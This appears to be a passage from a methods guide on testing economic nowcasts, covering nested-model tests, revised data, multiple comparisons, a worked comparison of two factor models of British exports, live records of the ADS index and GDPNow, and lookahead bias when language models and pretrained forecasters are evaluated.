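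Two models can also overlap without either containing the other. For example, one might add survey data to an autoregression while the other adds production data. If neither addition helps, both models reduce to the same autoregression and their loss differences shrink towards zero, which undermines the usual test. Forecasters used to need a preliminary test for this case, but Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, avoid that step by adding a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano ratio.

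### Testing the model or the routine

Clark and West test a null hypothesis about the true coefficients, whereas Giacomini and White compare whole forecasting routines, including their estimation error. Because Giacomini and White fix the length of the estimation window, the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic remains valid in large samples even for nested models.

The two tests can give opposite results and both be correct. Take the weak predictor from the earlier example, with a benefit of 0.01s² and an estimation cost of s²/T. With a rolling window of 60 months, the cost exceeds the benefit, so the smaller model predicts better. In a long enough replay, the Clark-West test would show that the predictor matters, and the Giacomini-White test would show that leaving it out improves the forecasts. The two models' forecasts are equally accurate only when the window is exactly 100 months.

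The theory does not cover expanding windows, because estimation error shrinks as the window grows, which keeps changing the comparison. For a model with few coefficients, the change during a replay may be small. For example, the squared error added by estimating this predictor's coefficient falls from 0.008s² to 0.006s² as the window grows from 120 to 168 months. Using the test as an approximation seems reasonable here, though it would be riskier for a model with dozens of coefficients and a short first window.

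Giacomini and White also provide a conditional version, which tests whether something known at the forecast origin predicts which method will do better next. A forecaster could check, for example, whether weak business surveys predict the quarters in which a factor model beats a simple average. If so, the forecaster could use the surveys to decide when to switch methods.

### Tests on revised data

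Vintage data complicate the test further. In the usual theory, if neither model contains the other and both are fitted by least squares, the forecaster can ignore estimation error when comparing their squared forecast errors. This works because least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the predictors, and the same should hold for the forecast errors.

Clark and McCracken (2009) show that noisy revisions can make the forecast error correlate with the predictor. If a conventionally trained model receives a first release of factory output that is too high by w, its prediction of exports is too high by bw, where b is the coefficient on output. This adds -bw to the forecast error (actual minus predicted), so the error's covariance with the predictor is -b times the variance of the noise. Because of this covariance, estimation error affects the variance of the test statistic, and the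 forecaster needs a corrected standard error.

In simulations with deliberately large noise, the ordinary test gave 11 to 12 percent false positives one quarter ahead instead of 5 percent, while the corrected test gave 4 to 5 percent. With noise closer to what US data show, the required correction was small in theory, and the two tests gave similar results one quarter ahead. Noise also made real differences harder to detect.

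The effect of data revisions can be much worse for nested models. In a simple example with large, predictable revisions, the ordinary test's false positive rate rose from 21 percent with 10 forecasts to 43 percent with 400. The corrected test's rate was about 6 percent. But its results were mixed in more realistic nested examples, and Clark and McCracken recommend using it alongside the conventional tests.

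They also compared two real-time models of US inflation, one based on GDP growth and the other on the output gap (how far output is from its trend). They scored one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 1985 to 2003 against figures published 13 quarters later. The difference in accuracy was significant with the ordinary standard error but not with the corrected one.

Comparing models that don't contain each other requires no correction if revisions are pure news. The same is true if the indicators are never revised and the forecaster trains and scores the models on the same release of the target, as Koenig and colleagues suggest. A model that nowcasts the first release of GDP from surveys and interest rates comes close to meeting this second condition.

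### Picking the best of many

These tests assume that the forecaster chose the two methods before seeing the results. If the forecaster tries many models, the best one can look significant by luck. If twenty models are exactly as accurate as the benchmark and their results are independent, the best model's test statistic would have to exceed 2.80, not 1.645, to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent. With 360 models, the threshold would be 3.63.

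Models that share data and methods tend to do well or badly together, so these thresholds are too strict for them. The reality check, which Halbert White published in 2000, uses the replay itself to find the right one:

1. Calculate each model's average gain over the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Build an artificial replay by drawing blocks of consecutive origins at random, keeping all the models' losses for an origin together.
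3. Subtract each model's original average gain from its gain in the artificial replay, so that no model has a real advantage, and note the largest result.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial replays whose largest result exceeds the original one.

The blocks preserve the correlation over time, and keeping the losses together preserves the correlation between models.

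The model confidence set of Hansen, Lunde and Nason needs no benchmark. It starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the forecaster drops the worst model and tests the rest again, stopping when the test no longer rejects. In long replays, a 90 percent set contains the best model at least 90 percent of the time. After a replay of 48 months, the set may still contain most of the candidates, which reflects the evidence better than naming a single winner. Neither method helps if the forecaster leaves out the variants that failed.

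A forecaster can also search over start dates for the test period. Suppose that in the 48-month example the new model was worse by 10 on average in the first 12 months and better by 30 in the other 36. If the test starts a year later and the standard deviation is still 90, the statistic before any allowance for correlation rises from 1.54 to 2.00 and passes the usual threshold. The forecaster could easily justify the later start as giving the models more data for their first estimate.

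Researchers have the same kind of freedom in choosing the length of the estimation window. Inoue and Rossi, in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that repeating a test with different windows amounts to data mining, and that a test with only one window may miss real predictive ability. Their test combines the results from a wide range of windows. Even without the formal test, plotting the gain against the window length or start date would show whether the result depends on one convenient choice.

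### Measuring the value of each feature

Comparing whole models doesn't show why one is more accurate. If the more accurate model has more factors, more data and a better treatment of outliers, any of these could explain the gain. Two recent studies varied such features systematically.

In *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models*, García-Albán and González-Astudillo (2026) switched four features of a 25-series factor model of US GDP on and off in every combination, which gave 16 models. For each feature, they averaged the differences across the eight pairs of models that differ only in that feature, so the result does not depend on one choice of benchmark. They nowcast the 40 quarters from 2015 to 2024 at seven horizons each. To measure uncertainty, they resampled whole quarters and kept each quarter's seven predictions together, which solves the problem of repeated nowcasts of the same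 quarter.

| Feature | Effect on squared error | Effect on the predicted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Each series can respond to the common factor with a lag | 16.8% lower | 7.6% better overall |
| The size of shocks changes over time | No consistent gain | Better in some periods, mainly before the pandemic |
| Long-run growth changes over time | 13.3% lower, but uncertain | 3 to 4% worse in the lower tail |
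| The model adjusts for outliers | No gain | Over 20% better in the upper tail, but uncertain |

Only the first feature helped consistently. The outlier adjustment is meant for extreme months, but it did not clearly improve central predictions during the pandemic and seemed to make them worse afterwards. The case for including long-run growth depends on how the forecasts are scored, since a forecaster who looked only at squared errors would probably include it, but one who cared about the risk of a slump might not.

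Results for separate episodes rest on very few quarters. The study also makes at least 64 comparisons, because it tests four features on at least four scores, in each of three episodes and in the full sample. About three of 64 would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The lagged response is more convincing than the other features because it improved several scores.

Van Rooijen, van Dijk and de Winter (2025), in *Designing a Nowcasting Model for GDP Growth*, tested 360 versions of a factor model for the Netherlands, using a ten-year rolling window and revised data with imitated publication delays. They regressed the logarithm of each squared error on indicators for the model's features and for the year. They give the number of forecast errors as 123,192 in the introduction and 167,076 in the description of the regression. Either way, the errors cover only 41 quarters of GDP,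 so the regression's standard errors have to allow for the many errors that share a quarter.

Including surveys clearly improved accuracy, and a dataset of 24 monthly series did as well as one with 129. With the pandemic excluded, leaving outliers untreated raised the squared error by up to 37 percent for predictions made before the quarter began. Using more than one factor reduced the squared error by up to 17 percent for estimates made after the quarter had ended, though most of the benefit came from the period since the pandemic. The day of the month on which the model was run made no significant difference.

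Both studies average the logarithms of squared errors, which changes what these percentages mean. Suppose one model has errors of 0.1 and 4 and another has errors of 0.2 and 3. When the logarithms are averaged, the first model's typical squared error is 33 percent lower, because halving a small error counts as much as halving a large one. But its mean squared error is 77 percent higher. Van Rooijen and colleagues chose squared errors because large errors are especially harmful for a central bank, and taking logarithms removes most of that extra weight. Logarithms also keep a few pandemic quarters from dominating the average, so they suit a study of features in ordinary times.

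Van Rooijen and colleagues combined the best features into a final model and compared it with the average of professional forecasts collected by Consensus Economics. The result depended on the first three quarters of 2020. For estimates dated early in the last month of the quarter, the professionals' RMSE was 33 percent lower than the model's over all 41 quarters. Without those three quarters, it was 43 percent higher, a difference that a Diebold-Mariano test found significant at the 5 percent level. The tests were one-sided and could detect only an advantage for the model, so they don't show whether the professionals' lead over the full period was due to chance.

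The comparison behind the significant result also favours the model. The model used revised data that the professionals did not have, and the researchers chose its features using errors from the same quarters on which they then tested it. The test would be fairer if they chose the features again at each origin using only earlier errors, or tested the model on quarters after 2023.

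## A worked example: two models of British exports

In the British exports exercise mentioned earlier, Mosley and colleagues compared two factor models on exports of nine groups of goods, from machinery and transport equipment to animal and vegetable oils. The exercise comes with its code and data, so anyone can follow it from the raw series to the final comparison and rerun it with changes.

### Data and models

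The export figures come from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), and the exercise assumes they are published two months late. The data run from January 2004 to October 2022, and the models predict monthly changes. The paper's text lists 434 indicators, but its code uses 436, the same number as in the sparseDFM package's help page, *UK Trade in Goods (Exports) Dataset* (2023).

| Series | Number | Delay in the replay | Latest month at the August 2018 origin |
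|---|---|---|---|
| Exports (the targets) | 9 | 2 months | June |
| Industrial production | 89 | 2 months | June |
| Consumer prices | 166 | 1 month | July |
| Producer prices | 153 | 1 month | July |
| Exchange rates | 12 | 1 month | July |
| Business and consumer confidence | 2 | 1 month | July |
| Google searches | 14 | None | August |

In a dynamic factor model, a few unobserved factors drive the common movements of many series. The factors partly carry over from month to month, and each series has a weight on each factor, called a loading. The regular version estimates every loading freely, while the sparse version, from *The Sparse Dynamic Factor Model* (Mosley, Chan and Gibberd, 2023), adds a penalty that sets many loadings to exactly zero.

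With 445 series and four factors, there are 1,780 loadings. The penalty applies to all of them except the 36 that belong to the export series. Its main purpose is to make the factors easier to interpret, as the first author explains in a doctoral thesis that repeats the exercise, *High-Dimensional Methods for Timely and Interpretable Economic Statistics* (Mosley, 2023). Any improvement in the nowcasts is secondary. In the sparse model, one factor mostly reflects producer prices and another mostly consumer prices, whereas in the regular model every group of series has large loadings on every factor.

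### From one origin to two predictions

At the first origin, August 2018, July is horizon 1 and August is horizon 2. The estimation window contains monthly changes from February 2004 onwards. Of the 445 series, 347 have a value for July, but only the 14 search series have one for August, so the model's August estimate relies mostly on how the factors usually develop.

The model multiplies its estimate of each month's factors by the loadings to get the predicted change in each export series. The code adds these changes to the June level to get the nowcasts for July and August. The window then grows by a month, and the code runs both models again. The 48th and last origin is July 2022, with predictions for June and July.

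The paper describes these as nowcasts one and two months before release, but the real leads are shorter. August search data are complete only at the end of August, and ONS usually updates its trade data between the 7th and the 11th of the month. The July figure would therefore come out about ten days after the nowcast, and the August figure about six weeks after it.

### The results

At each origin, the code averages the absolute errors of the nine series, which gives 48 values for each model and horizon. The table summarises them in millions of pounds.

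| | Regular, horizon 1 | Sparse, horizon 1 | Regular, horizon 2 | Sparse, horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 80.8 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 84.0 |
| Lower quartile | 152.4 | 141.1 | 201.8 | 161.9 |
| Median | 232.9 | 212.4 | 302.7 | 233.8 |
| Upper quartile | 455.1 | 306.9 | 515.1 | 366.4 |
| Largest | 1,990.4 | 2,030.4 | 2,162.3 | 2,129.2 |
| Mean | 373.7 | 297.2 | 437.1 | 357.6 |

The paper does not state the unit, but a comparison with published data indicates that it is millions of pounds. The package's nowcasts of fuel exports for September 2022 are about 5,400, and CEIC's *United Kingdom Trade Statistics*, which republishes ONS data, gives £5,996 million for August 2022. A mean of 297.2 is thus an average miss of £297 million per series, or about £2.7 billion over all nine if we ignore the signs. The error in total exports would usually be smaller, because misses in opposite directions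 partly cancel out.

At horizon 1, the sparse model's mean error is 20 percent lower than the regular model's, but its median is only 9 percent lower and its upper quartile is 33 percent lower. By a rough estimate from the quartiles, about two thirds of the total gain comes from the worst quarter of months, so a user would notice little difference in a typical month. In the very worst month, however, the sparse model's error is slightly larger, and that month accounts for 14 percent of its mean. If we drop each model's largest error, the mean falls to 339 for the regular model and 260 for the sparse model, and the sparse model's advantage rises to 23 percent.

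At horizon 2, the gain is more even. The sparse model's mean is 18 percent lower, its median 23 percent and its lower quartile 20 percent. Its advantage in typical months is therefore clearer for the current month than for the one before. However, the table sorts each model's errors separately, so it does not show how often the sparse model was closer.

### Why horizon 2 is only slightly worse

The lower errors at horizon 1 are only weak evidence that the indicators published one month late help, because errors in levels accumulate over the horizon anyway. If the errors in the two monthly changes were independent and equally large, the mean error would be √2 times as large at horizon 2, a rise of about 41 percent, to 529 for the regular model and 420 for the sparse one. The actual rises are 17 and 20 percent.

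These smaller rises imply a correlation of about -0.3 between the errors in the two changes, which is plausible if large shipments sometimes move from one month to another. This correlation would reduce the error at horizon 2 even if the indicators had no predictive value.

A forecaster could measure what the indicators contribute by treating the 333 series that arrive one month late as if they arrived two months late, then rerunning the replay. If the horizon 1 errors hardly changed, those series would be adding little.

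### What the replay does well

The code re-estimates all the coefficients of both models at every origin, and the package standardises the series within each window. The sparse model's penalty is also selected again each time, using an information criterion calculated on that window only. Later data therefore can't influence these steps.

The replay also imitates the ragged edge, but it delays exchange rates by a month even though they are available daily. This may make both models' errors slightly too large, especially at horizon 2.

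The selected penalty may depend on the range of values searched. On the full sample, the paper's search over 15 values selected a penalty of 4.54. The thesis's search used the same type of criterion over a wider range, which also included values close to 4.54, but selected 2.98. Each fit starts from the solution for the previous penalty, so the path of the search may affect the result. The replay uses the package's default range of 100 values. Repeating it with the paper's narrower range would show whether the nowcasts depend on the choice of range.

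### Revised data and a fixed number of factors

Every figure in the replay comes from one download because, as Mosley and colleagues explain, storing all the vintages back to 2018 would be difficult. Both models therefore start from a June figure that includes later revisions.

British trade data can change substantially within a month. investingLive's *Latest data released by ONS* (2020) shows that the release of 13 May 2020 revised the previous month's goods balance from -£11.5 billion to -£9.8 billion. A month later, investingLive shows a smaller revision, from -£12.5 billion to -£11.9 billion. The balance is exports minus imports, so these figures don't show how much of each revision came from exports. If exports accounted for half of the first revision, the average starting level would move by £94 million per series, almost a third of the sparse model's mean error at horizon 1.

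An error in the starting level affects both models equally, so real vintages would probably raise both errors and shrink the gap in percentage terms. Final data could also favour the sparse model. According to Mosley, that model's second factor depends almost entirely on industrial production and a few search terms, and early production figures are subject to revision.

A rerun would need vintages for only some of the 445 series. ONS keeps dated copies of its trade dataset, and a list from June 2018 shows roughly one a month back to December 2015. If later copies cover the test period and contain the nine series, a forecaster could combine them with old vintages of the production figures and leave the consumer prices and exchange rates as they are.

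The number of factors also depends on hindsight. A standard criterion selected seven factors on the full sample, but Mosley and colleagues chose four because a plot showed that more factors explained little extra variance. They used four at every origin, including those before the pandemic, although one of the sparse model's factors mainly captures the collapse of early 2020.

The criterion might well have selected a different number in August 2018. It adds a penalty for each factor of

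((n + p)/(np)) × log(min(n, p))

where n is the number of months and p the number of series. On the full sample, an extra factor has to reduce the unexplained variance by about 3.6 percent to be worth including. At the first origin, the threshold is 4.0 percent.

If four factors were too many in the early years, the regular model would lose more accuracy than the sparse one, because nothing limits its extra loadings. *Nowcasting economic activity in European regions using a mixed-frequency dynamic factor model* (2024) found signs of overfitting when the number of factors was too large. The fixed choice may therefore exaggerate the sparse model's advantage. If seven was the better number, the effect is harder to predict. Running both models with one to seven factors, and once with the number selected again at each origin, would show how the choice affects the comparison.

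### An average dominated by machinery

The nine series differ widely in size. In the regular model's nowcasts for September 2022, exports of machinery and transport equipment are about 180 times those of animal and vegetable oils. A 1 percent error on machinery adds £17 million to the nine-series average, while a 100 percent error on oils would add only £9 million.

The package's nowcasts for that month show how much the comparison can depend on the technical setup. The last column gives each group's share of the summed absolute differences between the two models.

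| Exports, September 2022 | Regular model, £ million | Sparse model, £ million | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery and transport | 14,967 | 12,777 | 59% |
| Miscellaneous manufactures | 4,575 | 3,896 | 18% |
| Material manufactures | 4,250 | 3,881 | 10% |
| Chemicals | 5,450 | 5,233 | 6% |
| Fuels | 5,435 | 5,444 | 0.3% |
| Animal and vegetable oils | 81 | 80 | 0.03% |
| Food, beverages and crude materials | 3,291 | 3,023 | 7% |

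The sparse model's 20 percent gain could have come from machinery alone, even if the model did worse on several smaller series. The model could also have done much better on the small series without much effect on the score. Both cases are consistent with the published average, so the bias could be in either direction.

The exports are in current prices, so rising prices also give later months more weight. Fuel exports averaged £2.2 billion a month from 1997 to early 2024 but reached a record £6.0 billion in August 2022, according to CEIC. The same percentage error therefore counts for far more at the end of the test than at the start. A table listing each model's nine errors separately would show where the gain comes from, and ratios of the two models' errors would put the series on a common scale.

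### No benchmark and no test

In the exercise, one factor model had smaller errors than the other. It doesn't compare either model with a simple rule, such as repeating the last published figure, so it doesn't show whether either is worth using.

The errors in the worst month suggest that this matters. That month may well be April 2020, when car plants closed and demand for oil fell sharply. ONS reported at the time that total exports of goods and services, excluding precious metals, fell by £9.0 billion that month. Spread over nine series, that is £1 billion each, roughly the error of a no-change forecast from March. The largest errors at horizon 1 are about £2 billion per series, twice as large.

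If the worst error was in April 2020, both models probably did much worse that month than a forecast of no change. They may have predicted too large a fall, since a linear model extrapolates when confidence and other indicators collapse. The comparison is rough because the ONS has since revised the figures and its total covers different items. The worst error may also have been in another month, since the published results don't date it.

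A no-change benchmark would be easy to add by setting the predicted changes to zero, but it would be weak when prices are rising. In *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024), a no-change nowcast of US GDP in current prices was too low in every quarter outside the 2008–2009 recession. A second benchmark that adds the average past change would avoid this bias, and an autoregression for each export series would be a stricter test.

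The thesis does include such benchmarks in another application, to electricity use in 42 university buildings. One hour ahead, the sparse factor model was the most accurate in 30 buildings, a sparse vector autoregression in 10 and a simple autoregression in 2. Six hours ahead, the sparse factor model was the most accurate in 39 buildings and the simple autoregression in 3. However, the test covers a single day and leaves out the regular factor model. These results are encouraging for the sparse model, but hourly electricity use follows a daily cycle that monthly exports lack.

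The comparison of the two factor models also lacks a significance test. At horizon 1, the average gain is £76 million. This would be significant at the 5 percent level if the 48 differences were uncorrelated and had a standard deviation below about £263 million. At horizon 2, the gain is £80 million. Allowing for a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring months and applying the short-replay correction lowers the limit to about £210 million.

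The gain could well pass a Diebold-Mariano test. The two models' largest errors are almost the same size, which suggests that their errors move together and that the differences between them vary much less than the errors do. Leaving out the test doesn't favour either model, but without it readers can't tell whether the gain is reliable or due to chance. The code already stores both models' monthly errors, so the test needs only a few more lines.

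### The pandemic months

Twenty-eight of the 48 months predicted at horizon 1 are from March 2020 or later. ONS estimated that exports fell 19.3 percent in the three months to April 2020, the largest three-month fall since comparable records began in 1997. The paper reports no separate results for the 20 months before the pandemic.

This could easily exaggerate the sparse model's advantage in ordinary times. Most of its gain at horizon 1 comes from months with large errors, and many of these probably fall after February 2020. The extreme months also stay in the expanding window, where they can distort the loadings for the rest of the test. The penalty may spare the sparse model some of this distortion, which would help a forecaster after a crisis but might help little in a calm period.

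Two checks would separate these effects. The first is to report the errors before and after March 2020 separately, which requires no new estimation. The second is to treat the spring of 2020 as missing in the estimation samples of later origins, which is simple because both models accept missing values anywhere in the data. If the regular model then became as accurate as the sparse model, the sparse model's advantage would be mostly resistance to outliers.

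Most of the other checks also take little computing time. The errors for each series, the benchmarks, the significance test and the date of the worst month need only the predictions the code already produces. New vintages or a different number of factors require a full rerun. The sparseDFM tutorial reports that one fit takes about 18 seconds for the regular model and two minutes for the sparse one with 15 penalty values. At that speed, 48 origins would take under two hours, though the default range of 100 penalties could take much longer.

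## Pretrained models and the record of live nowcasts

A replay with accurate vintages uses the data available at the time, but its model still reflects later experience, which is why Diebold ranks the live record above vintage data. The problem is worse for language models and other pretrained models, because their training data may include the outcomes.

### The ADS index in the spring of 2020

Diebold's example of a live record is the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti (ADS) index of US business conditions, which he helped to design. The Philadelphia Fed has published it since 5 December 2008. It is a factor model with six indicators: weekly unemployment claims, quarterly GDP and four monthly series (payrolls, industrial production, personal income excluding transfers, and manufacturing and trade sales). Its daily values go back to March 1960, and zero means average growth.

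The bank reruns the model about eight times a month, generally within two hours of a data release, and keeps every run. Each run also recalculates the values for all earlier days. Diebold could therefore compare the value users saw on a given day with the value a later run gave for the same day.

| Run in 2020 | News that day | Latest value of the index |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Benefit claims rise from 0.2 to 0.3 million | -0.2 |
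| 26 March | Claims jump far beyond any earlier figure | -14.5 |
| 2 April | Claims double again | -31.0 |
| 7 May | Claims are still very high, but falling | -0.6 |
| 8 May | Payrolls for April collapse | -36.2 |
| 4 June | Claims improve slightly | -16.8 |
| 5 June | Payrolls for May rise sharply | 2.6 |

Before 2020, the index had never fallen below -5. Later runs show a much smoother path through these months, with a single trough of about -27 in early April and a return to average growth in the first half of May. So on 8 May, users saw the deepest slump on record when growth was already close to average. The 7 May run had the current value about right but put the trough at only about -12.

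The swings follow from how the model works. It assumes that activity changes gradually, so it treated almost all of the first rise in claims as measurement error. When claims jumped again a week later, it estimated a deep and persistent slump. The index then recovered as claims eased, until the April payroll figure, published after the month had ended, pulled it down again.

Replaying this exact model on vintage data would reproduce the swings. But a model designed in 2022 would probably give claims less weight or allow for larger shocks, and its replay would then show much smaller swings that spring than users saw at the time.

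The ADS index did better after the 2007–2009 recession. Its real-time values showed well before the end of 2009 that the recession was over, whereas the committee that dates US recessions announced this in September 2010. However, the index has no published true value, so Diebold had to judge it mainly against its own later values, which could also be wrong.

### GDPNow and its changing model

Forecasts from GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's model of US GDP growth, can be compared with an official outcome for every quarter. The model forecasts 13 components of GDP from monthly data and combines them much as BEA does, without judgmental adjustments. Higgins (2025), who created the model, writes in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* that its first stored forecasts date from August 2011 and its first online forecasts from July 2014.

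The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) page reports a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.77 percentage points and a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 1.17. These figures compare the last nowcast before each release with the first official estimate, for the 56 quarters from the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025. The RMSE is 1.5 times the MAE, which is high enough to suggest that a few quarters with large errors account for much of the RMSE.

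More recent errors have varied. The first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.8 points above the final nowcast (Atlanta Fed, 2026). For the third quarter, the final nowcast was 3.3 percent (EconoTimes, *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth*, 2026) and the first estimate was 3.4 percent (BEA, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

The bank also replayed the model on revised data for 2000 to 2013 and got an RMSE of 1.15, almost the same as the live figure. The two periods share only ten quarters, and the live record includes the pandemic, so the similarity doesn't show that using revised data is harmless. The bank sees no compelling evidence that GDPNow is more accurate than professional forecasters.

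The average error since 2011 also mixes results from several versions of the model. The Atlanta Fed leaves the code unchanged from its first nowcast of a quarter until the first GDP estimate is out, and introduces any changes for the next quarter. It last updated its list of modifications on 30 October 2026, and the previous list was dated 23 December 2025. The bank says its forecasts have become more accurate over time, which suggests that the average of 0.77 could overstate the current version's error. But Higgins finds that GDP has become harder to nowcast since the pandemic, which would tend to make current errors larger.

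One of these changes shows how hindsight can enter a replay. US imports of gold bars surged in early 2025. On one official measure, gold imports averaged $29.1 billion a month in January and February. BEA leaves most of this gold out of GDP, but GDPNow treated it like other imports, which lowered its estimate of growth. Higgins (2025), in *The Switch*, calculated that a full correction would raise the first-quarter nowcast by 3.6 points. The correction within the model was a little more than half as large, partly because the model does not rely entirely on the monthly trade data.

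The bank introduced a gold-adjusted version on 6 March, more than a month after its first nowcast for the quarter, and made it the standard model on 30 April. The final unadjusted nowcast had the largest error since 2020. A replay of today's GDPNow on the February 2025 vintages would include the gold adjustment and so avoid part of an error that users saw at the time.

Mish, in *Statement from Pat Higgins on Gold Impact to GDPNow Forecast*, quotes Higgins as saying that the bank once made an exception to its rule against changes within a quarter, when it changed the code in spring 2020. Anyone replaying a model from that period would have to decide whether its forecaster would have done the same.

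Forecasters who keep a live record can make it easier to interpret by storing the model version with each nowcast and running the old version alongside the new one for a while. The Atlanta Fed (2017) compared two versions this way for the third quarter of 2017, when the old one predicted 2.5 percent and the new one 2.3 percent. The old version was closer, but one quarter is far too little data to tell which is better.

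A live record can also have gaps. According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025), the New York Fed stopped publishing its weekly nowcast in September 2021, when the pandemic was causing problems for its model, and relaunched it two years later. The average error of the published nowcasts therefore leaves out quarters in which the model would probably have done badly.

### Why cutting off the data is not enough

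Withholding later data is enough to keep it from influencing a regression's forecasts, because a regression uses only the data in its estimation sample. A language model has also been trained on a large body of text, which may include news reports of the figures it is supposed to predict. In the exports example, a forecaster could give a language model only the figures published by 28 August, but the model's prediction might still reflect the published figure for August exports if its training text included the October press release.

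The usual checks would miss this leak. Deleting all later figures from the raw files and rerunning the program, as suggested earlier, would give identical predictions, because the leak is in the model's parameters. Using first releases instead of revised data wouldn't help either, since newspapers report first releases more widely than revisions.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured how much language models remember. They collected 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, including monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, using the values published at the time. For each numerical fact, the model had to choose among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. Picking the value closest to last month's is often correct, so they counted only the questions where that rule fails, plus the rate decisions. Guessing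 would be right about 27 percent of the time.

GPT-5 answered 76 percent of the questions correctly, although it labeled only 38 percent of the full set of facts as known. When it labeled a fact as unknown, it still chose the right answer 61 percent of the time. A forecaster therefore can't remove the leak by keeping only the months that a model labels as unknown.

According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that a language model often reproduced economic and financial values from before its training cutoff almost verbatim.

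### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Telling the model to answer as of the forecast origin had little effect on its answers when Qian and colleagues tested this fix. After they added an instruction to assume an earlier date, GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed.

Eliseev and Seleznev, in *Fake Date Tests* (2026), gave models recent figures for US interest rates, growth and inflation, told them to use no knowledge from after a cutoff date, and compared their forecasts under real and fake dates. If a model relied only on the figures supplied, the date should make no difference. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, report that the forecasts differed significantly and that no modern model passed the first version of the test. The test doesn't measure how much accuracy the models gain,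 since a date can change a forecast without improving it.

Removing the dates doesn't reliably hide the period from a model either. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) gave a GPT-6 model an undated description of economic conditions and asked it for the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment. The model's answers were within 2.2 points of the actual index on average.

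But a model that can recall a figure does not necessarily use it in a forecast. If the simulation's forecasts came from memory, the model's errors in recalling the index should reappear in them, and the same researchers found no sign of this. The simulation's advantage over a no-change forecast was also larger in months for which the model could not recall the index, at least for the biggest movements.

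Arunkumar and colleagues tried to measure the effect on GDP nowcasts directly. They used language models to turn statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee into signals for a nowcasting model, which also used 11 indicators in their original vintages. For comparison, they used small models, each trained only on text up to the end of a given year. They matched each document with a model whose training ended before the document appeared.

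First, they tested memory by giving each model only a date and asking whether growth in that quarter was above or below 2 percent. They scored the answers by the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a weak one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A model trained on text up to 2011 still scored 0.60 for the quarters from 2012 to 2024, although it could not have known their growth. It probably had general expectations about periods that happened to fit. A score above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of memory. However, six of the seven modern models scored significantly higher than the models trained without later text.

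The effect on the nowcasts was too small to detect. Over 50 quarters, the models with possible hindsight changed the RMSE by a few percent, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 to 13 percent. The nowcasting model also failed to beat a running average of past growth, so it was poorly suited to measuring the value of anything added to it. Hindsight could still matter in a better nowcasting model.

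There is strong evidence that language models have memorized economic figures, but mixed evidence that this improves their nowcasts. A forecaster who tests a model on dates inside its training period can't tell how much of its accuracy comes from memorization. The stated training cutoff is an imperfect guide to where that period ends. Qian and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, although its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. It is safer to score only outcomes published after the model's release, provided the developer has not updated it since and it can't search the web for the answer.

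### Training only on what existed at the time

Another remedy is to train a separate model for each forecast origin, so that it has no knowledge of later events. The small models that Arunkumar and colleagues used for comparison do this for text, but they are much less capable. Qian and colleagues tested three families of such models and found their recall of facts to be close to guessing, both before and after their training cutoffs.

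It is easier with numbers. *MACROCAST* describes a forecasting model with one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, which its developers consider the strongest general-purpose model of this type. Large forecasting models can leak in two ways, because they may have been trained on the outcomes and because their training data include later revisions. To avoid both, the developers trained theirs in two stages:

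1. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, jumps and spikes, which contain no real data. This took about a day.
2. At each forecast origin, they estimated several standard models on the vintage of that month and simulated artificial histories from them. They added histories made by reshuffling blocks of the same vintage, and continued the training on all of these. This took nine minutes per origin, plus the time to prepare the histories.

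The model was tested on 123 monthly US series, using vintages from August 1999 to December 2024 and an expanding window. The benchmark was an autoregression with one lag. Predictions were scored against figures published about six months after each target month, and January to June 2020 was left out.

The table gives each model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's. The figure for all series is the median ratio. For series published one month late, horizons 0 and 1 in the original numbering are horizons 1 and 2 here.

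| Model | All series, horizon 1 | All series, horizon 2 | Payrolls, horizon 1 | Payrolls, horizon 2 | Unemployment, horizon 1 | Unemployment, horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 0.855 | 0.834 | 0.814 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.873 | 1.011 | 0.938 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.777 | 0.849 | 0.852 | 0.811 |
| *MACROCAST* | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.731 | 0.747 | 0.951 | 0.958 |

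The model's typical gain over the autoregression was only 3 or 4 percent, but at horizon 2 it beat that benchmark on about 86 percent of the series. It did especially well on payrolls, reducing the error by about a quarter at both horizons. For unemployment, the Bayesian VAR and Chronos-2 were clearly better.

Chronos-2's training data may include some of the outcomes, so its small lead at horizon 1 could be due to skill or to memorization. The comparison still shows that a much smaller model can do about as well without any later data.

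The developers acknowledge two departures from strict real time. First, they took the rules for transforming each series, and part of the list of series to exclude, from a 2016 study based on the full revised sample. Second, they used types of artificial series and settings that other researchers had designed. They regard the second as harmless because the first stage of training uses no real data.

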